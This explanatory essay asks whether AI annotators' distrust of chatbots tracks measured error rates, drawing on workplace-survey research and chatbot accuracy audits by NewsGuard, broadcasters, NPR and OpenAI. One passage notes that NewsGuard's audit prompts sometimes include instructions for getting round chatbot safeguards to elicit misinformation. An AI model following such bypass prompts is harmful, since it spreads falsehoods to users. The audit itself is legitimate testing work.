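Researchers have used employees' Glassdoor reviews to test whether unhappy staff are a sign of fraud. In *Corporate Culture and Financial Reporting Risk*, Ji, Rozenbaum and Welch (2017) matched more than a million ratings from 2008 to 2015, covering 14,282 firm-years (one firm in one year), with fraud enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. A firm whose average job satisfaction rating was one star lower had about 50% higher odds of enforcement for fraud in that year. Ratings from the year before the fraud also predicted enforcement, but ratings from the year after did not.

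That order suggests staff weren't simply reacting to the fraud. Ji and colleagues think managers under pressure to meet targets first push their staff harder and then manipulate the accounts. But enforcement records include only fraud that the regulator caught, and unhappy employees may be more willing to report their employers. If so, low ratings might partly predict which frauds are discovered.

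*Financial Misconduct and Changes in Employee Satisfaction* (Zhou and Makridis, 2019) found that employee satisfaction ratings fell by 0.20 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings usually vary) during misconduct and by 0.32 after it was announced. During the misconduct, the fall was concentrated among older employees and those in the same state as the firm's headquarters, who were more likely to know what was happening. Employees in other states gave slightly higher ratings than before.

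Campbell and Shang (2021), in *Tone at the Bottom*, studied the wording of Glassdoor reviews rather than the star ratings. They identified words that were more common before a firm broke the rules, then tested whether those words could predict violations in separate data. The words improved predictions even after accounting for the firm's size, performance, press coverage and earlier violations. They were most useful for longer-term predictions about firms with little history of misconduct, where outsiders would have the least other evidence. The sample covered more than 4,000 public companies, according to a consultant's blog post, Wadds' *Glassdoor reviews as a signal of corporate misconduct*.

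Few of the words linked to wrongdoing describe a crime. Good Jobs First, which tracks corporate violations, quotes a Wall Street Journal list that includes "favoritism", "hostile" and "strict". Complaints about how a company treats its staff can therefore contain some information about other kinds of wrongdoing, presumably because the same managers cause both. This is a reason not to dismiss Brook Hansen's distrust of AI companies entirely, even though it stems from how they treat workers. If companies that treat annotators badly also tend to release unreliable models, distrust like hers would be more common among annotators who work on the worse models, but nobody has shown that these companies' models are less reliable.

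### Safety ratings and accidents

Research on workplace accidents is older, and it distinguishes more carefully between workers' views predicting accidents and reacting to them. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) combined studies in which workers rated their employers' safety policies and practices. Across 11 results with a combined sample of about 450, groups that gave better ratings had fewer injuries afterwards, with a correlation of −0.24, which explains about 6% of the variation in injuries. In ten other results, the correlation between earlier injuries and later ratings was slightly stronger, at −0.29.

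An earlier meta-analysis by Clarke, which Beus and colleagues discuss, found the opposite pattern. Ratings correlated more strongly with later injuries (−0.33) than with earlier ones (−0.22). Clarke mixed individuals' ratings with those of whole groups, which may explain the disagreement. Both analyses support the idea that ratings partly predict injuries and partly reflect earlier ones, but they don't settle which relationship is stronger.

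A group's average opinion correlated more strongly with past injuries (−0.29) than an individual's opinion did (−0.16). A family that hears from only one annotator doesn't get the benefit of averaging.

Safety ratings also predicted injuries more weakly when researchers counted injuries over a longer period, perhaps because equipment, managers and procedures change. AI models change faster than most factories, so an annotator's opinion may go out of date within months.

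Injury records are also incomplete. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that workers may leave up to two-thirds of injuries and illnesses unreported, partly because they fear discipline. If workers who distrust their managers report fewer injuries, an unsafe workplace can look safe in the records, which would make their distrust seem less accurate than it was.

### Alarms that proved unfounded

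Workers who notice that several colleagues have cancer sometimes suspect the workplace, and in the United States they can ask the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) to investigate. NIOSH's *Occupational Cancer* gives the example of an elementary school. The types of cancer were not unusual for employees of that age and sex, and investigators found no known hazardous exposure. The building had opened in 1992, too recently to have caused cancers that take many years to develop. The investigators concluded that the work was unlikely to be the cause.

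Between 2001 and 2020, the agency handled 174 requests that included concerns about cancer. Investigators reached a conclusion about a possible cluster in 158 of them and found no cluster in 151 (96%). They visited only 22 of the 174 workplaces and reviewed records for 63, so some of these conclusions rest on limited evidence. Even a thorough investigation may be unable to rule out a small increase in risk when there are only a few cases in a small workforce.

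The workers were usually right that their colleagues were ill, but they could not see how often the same number of cases occurs by chance. Suppose 100,000 workplaces each expect two cases of cancer in ten years. By chance alone, about 450 of them will have seven or more. Employees at those workplaces will be alarmed, while employees at the others will not call an investigator because their number of cases is ordinary.

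This is closer to the Guardian raters' situation than the hospital surveys are. The NHS surveys staff at every hospital, including those with no complaints, whereas the agency hears only from workplaces where somebody is worried.

### Rankings and absolute rates

Even a good staff survey is better at comparing workplaces than at measuring how often each one fails. Pinder suggested that a patient choosing between two hospitals would find it useful to know that 98% of staff would recommend one and 60% the other. But the patient couldn't work out from those percentages how often either hospital harms patients.

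The percentages also depend on who answers. Borrelli and colleagues found that 80% of staff recommended their hospital's care in the April-to-June survey, but 70% did in the longer annual survey each autumn. The autumn response rate was 44%, compared with an average of 19% over the whole year. It is more likely that dissatisfied staff tended to ignore the short surveys than that care became so much worse every autumn and then recovered. That would be the opposite of the usual worry that people with grievances are the keenest to respond.

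The percentages also depend on what researchers count as a recommendation. Borrelli and colleagues counted staff who were "likely" or "extremely likely" to recommend their hospital. *LGBTQ+ Inclusive Policies, Nurse Job Outcomes, and Quality of Care in Hospitals*, a study of nurses, counted only those who answered "definitely yes".

A ranking can still be correct if these problems affect every workplace in the same way. Suppose three models fail 2%, 5% and 10% of the time, and 26%, 35% and 50% of their annotators distrust them. If distrustful annotators are four times as likely as others to answer a survey, 58%, 68% and 80% of respondents will be distrustful. These figures are much too high, but they still put the models in the right order.

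The models' order can change if the bias differs between them. Suppose the vendor for the best model has just cut pay, and it is the only vendor where distrustful annotators are four times as likely as others to answer the survey. Measured distrust will then be 58%, 35% and 50%, which makes the best model look like the worst.

Rankings also do little to identify individual cases when failures are rare. Zhou and Makridis built a statistical model to flag quarters in which a firm was committing misconduct. Using financial data alone, it identified 8 of 13 such quarters. With employee ratings added, it identified 11, but it also produced 954 false alarms. Only about 1% of the flagged quarters involved known misconduct, although that was more than four times the average rate. These results are probably too favourable, because Zhou and Makridis tested the model on the same data they used to build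 it.

### How annotation compares

Hospital surveys have several features that make staff opinion informative, and annotators' public statements lack most of them.

| | NHS staff surveys | Glassdoor reviews | Annotators' public statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | All staff or a random sample, of whom roughly half reply | Volunteers, some of whom post to gain access to the site | Survey volunteers and people a reporter has found |
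| Same question at many sites | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sight of ordinary cases | Yes, for staff who treat patients | Ordinary working life, but seldom the fraud itself | Seldom, because many tasks favour hard prompts |
| Outcome measured by others | Deaths compared with the number expected | Enforcement, which misses undetected fraud | Error rates exist, but nobody has matched them to annotators' answers |

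Vendors could fix the first two fairly cheaply. They have lists of their annotators, and Oxford Economics has already surveyed a random selection of annotators on Outlier. Asking the same question about several models would mainly require the vendors' cooperation.

The third is harder to fix. A nurse looks after the patients whose deaths appear in the hospital's figures, but an annotator may spend her days on prompts that few users would send. Her opinion could still help rank models if annotators on every model received a similar mix of hard and easy prompts. But if one developer gave its annotators mainly adversarial tasks and another gave its annotators mainly routine checks, the comparison would be unfair to the first developer's model.

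### A comparison across models

A study of annotators could use the NHS question almost unchanged: "If a friend or relative asked this model a factual question, would you be happy for them to rely on the answer?" An independent research institute would ask a random sample of annotators on each of several models and publish the response rates. With 400 replies per model, the margin of error from sampling would be about five percentage points.

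Developers would have to waive their nondisclosure agreements for this one question. Many annotators don't know whose model they are rating, so they would answer about the project they were on. The vendor would then tell the researchers which model and version that project involved. The researchers would also record whether each annotator worked on adversarial tasks, so they could compare annotators doing similar work.

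Meanwhile, qualified people with no connection to the developers would check a random sample of each model's answers to ordinary users' questions. They would need to test the same version in the same few weeks. Annotators would need to answer before anyone published the error rates, since Glassdoor ratings fell most after misconduct became public. Repeating the study for new versions would help show whether distrust rises before errors become known or only afterwards.

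The main weakness would be the small number of models. With 147 hospitals, a correlation of about 0.16 is statistically significant by the usual standard. With ten models, it would have to be about 0.63, so a relationship as weak as the one between safety ratings and injuries would probably be missed. The researchers could get 50 comparisons from ten models by treating medicine, law, history, programming and arithmetic separately, although the five results from each model would not be fully independent.

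The researchers should also test whether distrust adds to what the public can already learn from benchmark scores, as Campbell and Shang did with firms' earlier violations. If annotators noticed failures that the benchmarks missed, a developer or regulator could use their answers to decide which models to test more thoroughly. The researchers could also use the results to replace the invented percentages in a likelihood ratio with measured ones, such as the share of annotators who distrust a model that fails 2% of the time and the share who distrust one that fails 10% of the time.

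## How annotators' distrust compares with measured error rates

Nobody has run a study comparing annotators' distrust with measured error rates, but news organisations, NewsGuard and OpenAI have measured how often chatbots get things wrong. The error rates they found range from about 5% of answers to nearly half, mostly because the testers asked different questions and counted different things as wrong.

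### NewsGuard's audit of August 2025

Varsha Bansal cited a NewsGuard audit alongside the raters' accounts in the Guardian. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their responses in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard blames web search, which let chatbots answer questions about recent events that they had once declined, but sometimes led them to treat propaganda sites as reliable.

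For NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts pick ten false claims that are spreading online, about politics, health, international affairs or companies, and put each one to every chatbot in three ways, for a total of 30 prompts per chatbot. They ask about the claim neutrally, ask for more details as if it were true, and try to get the chatbot to generate misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting round its safeguards. An answer that repeats the claim counts as misinformation even if it also urges caution.

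Every prompt concerns a falsehood, and a third of them imitate a propagandist. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* calls this "a feature, not a bug", because some real users do have an agenda. But the three kinds of prompt are unlikely to be equally common in real life. Suppose a chatbot repeats the claim in response to 15% of the neutral prompts, 30% of the leading ones and 60% of the propagandist's. Its score will be 35%, but someone who asks a neutral question will get a false answer only 15% of the time, and that rate applies only to questions about current hoaxes.

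The apparent doubling is also less alarming than it sounds, because the chatbots had stopped refusing to answer and so gave more correct answers as well as more false ones. In August 2024 they repeated 18% of the claims, debunked 51% and declined to answer the other 31% of the prompts. A year later they repeated 35% and debunked 65%. Among the prompts they answered, the share of false answers rose from 26% to 35%. NewsGuard (2025) acknowledges in its press release that if refusals count as failures, the failure rate fell from 49% to 35%. The change helped people who needed the hoax explained but hurt those who would have looked elsewhere after a refusal.

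Ten claims a month are too few to establish a trend. A single hoax that fooled every chatbot on all three prompts would add ten percentage points to the rate. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives a rate of 20% for false claims one month before the 35%, and shows the wider failure rate dropping from 40% to 25% between June and July. The rise to 35% is also small when measured from NewsGuard's first monthly audit, in 2024, when 90 of 300 responses (30%) contained misinformation, according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation*. In January 2026 the rate was just over 28% for 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026).

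Individual products differed widely from the average. According to The Decoder, Claude repeated 10% of the claims in August 2025, Gemini repeated about 17%, and Perplexity, which had debunked every claim a year earlier, repeated almost half. Each product was tested on only 30 prompts, so Claude's 10% represents three answers.

NewsGuard has an interest in these results, just as annotators have an interest in better pay. It sells data for making AI models more reliable and has quoted the 35% figure to promote one of its own AI products. But it publishes its scoring rules and offers sample prompts to researchers who want to check its findings, while annotators under nondisclosure agreements can't share their evidence as openly.

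### The broadcasters' study

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC asked questions closer to everyday use. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025. They chose questions that audiences had asked, such as how many people died in the Myanmar earthquake. Journalists then judged 2,709 answers.

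They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. That figure combines several kinds of fault, so it is not a rate of factual errors. The most common fault was poor sourcing (31%), such as a link that did not support the claim next to it. Only 20% of answers had a significant problem with accuracy, which included misquotation, and 14% lacked important context.

Gemini had a significant sourcing problem in 72% of its answers, at least three times the rate of any other assistant, but all four assistants had accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of answers. A rater would therefore have thought Gemini much the worst of the four when scoring groundedness, but would hardly have noticed a difference when scoring factuality.

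How often answers had problems depended as much on the question as on the assistant. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants did worst on fast-moving stories and on questions that mixed fact with opinion.

Two features of the study probably raised the rates. The prompts asked the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible. Few users ask for this, and it gave the assistants an extra way to fail. The judges also worked for organisations that compete with chatbots for an audience and want regulators to act. But they were qualified to judge news, and many of the errors they describe are beyond dispute. In one answer, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and also gave the date of his death.

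The BBC had done a similar test on answers from December 2024. Between the two rounds, the share of its answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. The share with an accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%. That drop could be due to chance, because there were only 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second.

### Tests from 2026

In July 2026, NPR, the American public radio network, tested six chatbots with NewsGuard's help (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). The questions were based on 15 false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia or by their supporters. For each story, the testers asked a neutral question and a leading one, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had shelled. They did not include the kind of prompt a propagandist would write.

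The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, meaning that the answer started correctly, analysed the claim accurately and reached the right conclusion. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that only 12 of 180 answers, or about 7%, failed to challenge the false story at all. The remaining answers, nearly a fifth, were muddled. Meta AI, for example, repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France and did not mention until its sixth paragraph that it could not confirm the numbers. The failure rate is therefore 7% or about 25%, depending on whether muddled answers count as failures.

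NPR also tested search engines, which people might use instead of chatbots. On 18 of 120 pages of search results (15%), every relevant link repeated the falsehood. The test was lenient, since a page passed if it had even one good link among several bad ones. A relative who gives up chatbots on an annotator's advice and goes back to ordinary search might therefore see propaganda more often, at least on subjects like these. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both chatbots and ordinary search, although Google's debunked most of the stories. Google objected that the questions were "rare" and that many of the failed answers contained useful context and links.

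Forum AI, which also tests chatbots, found a much higher error rate in May 2026 after putting more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. According to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. NPR judged the gist of each answer rather than checking every sentence, so a long answer that correctly rejected a hoax but got a date wrong could pass NPR's test and still contain an error by Forum AI's standard.

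For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood on the more sensitive political questions. The recurring faults were presenting old figures as current and rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied throughout the country. Some chatbots also changed their answers from one day to the next. A relative who tests a chatbot once, as Krista Pawloski recommends, could miss these changes.

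### Error rates on real traffic

None of these tests used a random sample of what people ask. OpenAI came closer in August 2025, when it published a chart alongside GPT-5 with its own count of errors on real ChatGPT traffic, with web browsing switched on. GPT-4o made at least one major incorrect claim in 20.6% of its responses. The model that OpenAI describes as its successor, gpt-5-main, did so in 11.6%. The rate was 22.0% for o3, a model built to reason at length before answering, and 4.8% for its successor, gpt-5-thinking.

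These figures support the annotators' distrust more than any of the audits do. An annotator who warned her family in early 2025 that about one chatbot answer in five contained a serious mistake would have been right about GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's own figures. By the end of that summer, the same estimate would have been about twice the measured rate for one of the new models and four times the rate for the other.

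OpenAI had an interest in making GPT-5 look good, and poor results for its older models helped. Still, the company was admitting that products it had sold for months were wrong that often. An outsider would find it hard to measure the error rates better, because only OpenAI has access to its traffic.

The chart also shows that about 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's individual claims were wrong. An average response contained 7.2 correct claims, or about 7.5 claims in all. If the errors had been independent, about 29% of responses would have contained at least one error. Only 4.8% contained a major error, so most errors must have been minor or concentrated in a few responses.

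A later OpenAI document shows how much measured error rates depend on the method. Aigazine, a technology site, reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking made incorrect claims in 0.8% of cases and at least one major error in 5.8% of responses. The same document gives GPT-5 Thinking rates of 1.1% and 7.3%, instead of the 4.5% and 4.8% in the earlier chart. The first rate fell by about three-quarters and the second rose by about half for the same model, presumably because OpenAI had changed the prompts, the grading or the way it divided responses into claims. Within the later document, the share of responses with a major error improved from 7.3% for GPT-5 to 5.8% for GPT-5.2, but comparing that 5.8% with GPT-5's original 4.8% would suggest that the models were getting worse.

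An AI model with web access graded the responses for the later document. Like a human rater, it could reject some good responses, which would make a low failure rate look higher than it is.

Some announcements give only relative figures. Peters reports in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on prompts about medicine, law and finance. The rate could have fallen from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to just under 1%, and the difference would matter a great deal to a patient.

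Developers also publish error rates from deliberately hard tests. According to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more*, OpenAI's o4-mini hallucinated in 48% of its responses in 2025 on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. To test whether GPT-5.6 would produce forbidden content, OpenAI chose examples that its existing models were not handling well, and it warns that the resulting error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The same warning would apply to many annotators' experience of the models.

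### Why the rates differ

| Test | Date | Models | Prompts | Counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid.Technology, on PersonQA | 2025 | o4-mini | Hard questions about people | A hallucination | 48% |
| EBU | May–June 2025 | Four free assistants | 30 news questions from audiences | Significant accuracy problem | 20% |
| NewsGuard | August 2025 | Ten chatbots | Ten current hoaxes, each put in three ways | Repeating the hoax | 35% |
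| OpenAI | August 2025 | GPT-4o | ChatGPT traffic | At least one major false claim | 20.6% |
| OpenAI | August 2025 | gpt-5-thinking | ChatGPT traffic | At least one major false claim | 4.8% |
| Aigazine, on OpenAI | Late 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Prompts designed to resemble ChatGPT traffic | At least one major error | 5.8% |
| NewsGuard | January 2026 | 11 chatbots | Ten current hoaxes | Repeating the hoax | Just over 28% |
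| Bloomberg, on Forum AI | May 2026 | Four chatbots | Questions about elections | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| NPR | July 2026 | Six chatbots | 30 questions about state propaganda | Not challenging the falsehood at all | 7% |

The two highest rates for 2025 come from prompts on which the testers expected trouble, and the lowest comes from ordinary traffic. These results can all be true of one chatbot. Suppose it repeats 35% of current hoaxes and gets 5% of other questions wrong. If one question in 100 concerns a hoax, its overall failure rate is

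0.01 × 35% + 0.99 × 5% = 5.3%.

Much of the remaining difference comes from what each test counts as an error. NPR's 7% and Forum AI's 36% come from overlapping sets of chatbots tested two months apart, but NPR's figure is the share of answers that let a central falsehood pass, while Forum AI's is the share with any factual error. Newer models also explain some of the differences, but only tests that keep the prompts and grading the same can show how much.

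### Which of the annotators' claims hold up

The complaint that chatbots state falsehoods confidently has the most support. When broadcasters asked why two NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini denied that this had happened and suggested that the user might be thinking of a film. The astronauts had been there for nine months instead of the planned eight days. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that many of the wrong or biased answers in Forum AI's study were stated with a confidence that made them more misleading. Chatbots make the same kind of error on everyday questions. In a test by the British consumer organisation Which?, ChatGPT wrongly said that travel insurance was mandatory for visits to the Schengen area, and Copilot wrongly said that passengers are always entitled to a full refund when a flight is cancelled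 or delayed.

Weak medical answers are harder to assess, because none of these tests gives a separate error rate for health. In one example from the EBU report, Copilot said that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006, but a single example can't show how often this happens. The woman who rates AI Overviews gets some indirect support from researchers at Washington University in St. Louis. According to NPR, they found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine of the claims in Google's summaries. Most of those claims lacked a citation, and only a small fraction were fabrications. This is evidence of poor groundedness across all subjects, and is little help in estimating how many health answers are false.

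The history graduate's complaint about political subjects is partly out of date, because the model he used refused to answer and refusals have since nearly disappeared. NewsGuard recorded none in August 2025, and the broadcasters recorded 17 in 3,113 questions. But none of these tests appears to have compared answers about Palestinian and Israeli history, so a newer model might answer questions about both and still treat them unequally.

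There is good evidence of other political bias. NPR describes a study in Nature in which models gave more positive answers about China's government when asked in Chinese than when asked the same questions in English. When NPR's testers asked ChatGPT in English about a petition against Taiwan's president, it warned that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. According to NewsGuard, when DeepSeek was asked a similar question in Mandarin, it cited Russian state media to claim that more than a third of Taiwan's population had signed. An August 2026 audit reported in Mediaweek's *Study* (2026) found that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time. An annotator who works only in English might never see this bias.

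Most of the Guardian's interviews took place in 2025 and concern models that developers have since replaced. In 2026, chatbots still had the kinds of fault the raters described, such as giving outdated facts and misplaced assurances, but a family that judged that year's ChatGPT by a warning from early 2025 would probably have overestimated how often it was wrong.

### AI experts, programmers and developers' staff

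Other people who know AI well are more enthusiastic. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 56% of American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults. But Pew's experts had chosen careers in AI, and many presumably gain from its success. The question was also about society's future, so a researcher could answer positively while believing that today's chatbots get a fifth of their answers wrong.

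Programmers are better placed to notice errors. They choose their own tasks, so the failures they see matter to them, and they can run the code to see whether it works. In the Stack Overflow survey, many of them distrusted the accuracy of tools that they used or planned to use. They could use such tools because code is easy to check, whereas a person with a question about two medicines can't test the answer at her desk. Even programmers miss some errors. In the study by Wen and colleagues, faulty programs passed the evaluators' tests.

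Staff at AI companies rely on the models even more heavily. Anthropic stated in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic had a strong incentive to report a high number, because it sells Claude to programmers and was addressing investors. But relying on Claude this much would harm the company's own products if the code did not work, so doing so is stronger evidence of confidence than a favourable survey answer would be.

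Even so, the 90% is a share of finished code, not a success rate. Claude could write all the finished code even if its first attempts failed half the time, as long as engineers sent the work back until it passed their tests and review. The filing shows that Claude is useful where people and computers can catch its mistakes. An annotator can accept that and still distrust the same model's answers about history or health.

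### The public, and people who know less about AI

A Reuters Institute survey in nine countries found that 38% of people had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025, but only 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*). This use may do less harm than the audits suggest. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, reports that about one in eight voters consulted chatbots around the 2024 general election and finds little evidence that conversational AI left people less informed.

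People who use AI more often tend to trust it more. In YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding*, 43% of Britons who look up facts with AI every day gave chatbots at least six out of ten for trustworthiness, while only 3% of those who had never used AI considered it a trustworthy source. Experience may build trust, but people who distrust AI are also unlikely to use it every day. Annotators are unusual because they have to keep using models they distrust.

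Among people who use AI for facts, 21% of those who often encountered hallucinations trusted chatbots, compared with 35% of those who seldom or never encountered them. This fits the Guardian raters' explanation that seeing errors made them distrustful. But distrust could also lead people to notice more errors, since sceptics may look harder for them, as they seemed to in Beck's experiment with emissions tables.

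One in nine of the daily users said they had never encountered a hallucination. If 5% of answers contained a major error, someone who asked one question a day for three months would have about a 1% chance of never encountering one. Some of these people may ask very easy questions, but most have probably read false answers without noticing, so their trust is poor evidence that the answers were right.

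In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Tully, Longoni and Appel found that people who knew less about AI were typically more willing to use it. The paper combines data from several countries with six further studies. People who knew less were also more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to require human qualities. The link between knowing less and being willing to use AI was weaker for tasks that did not seem to require those qualities.

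Pew's enthusiastic experts don't refute this, because expecting AI to benefit the country is different from wanting to use it, and people who make a career of AI are an unusual group. The most important result for annotators is that differences in how capable people thought AI was did not account for the link. A person can therefore lose interest in AI by learning how it works, without coming to believe it is wrong more often. Several of the Guardian's raters said they had learned on the job both how chatbots work and how wrong the output can be. Learning how chatbots work might have caused some of their reluctance to use AI, even if the models had made very few mistakes.
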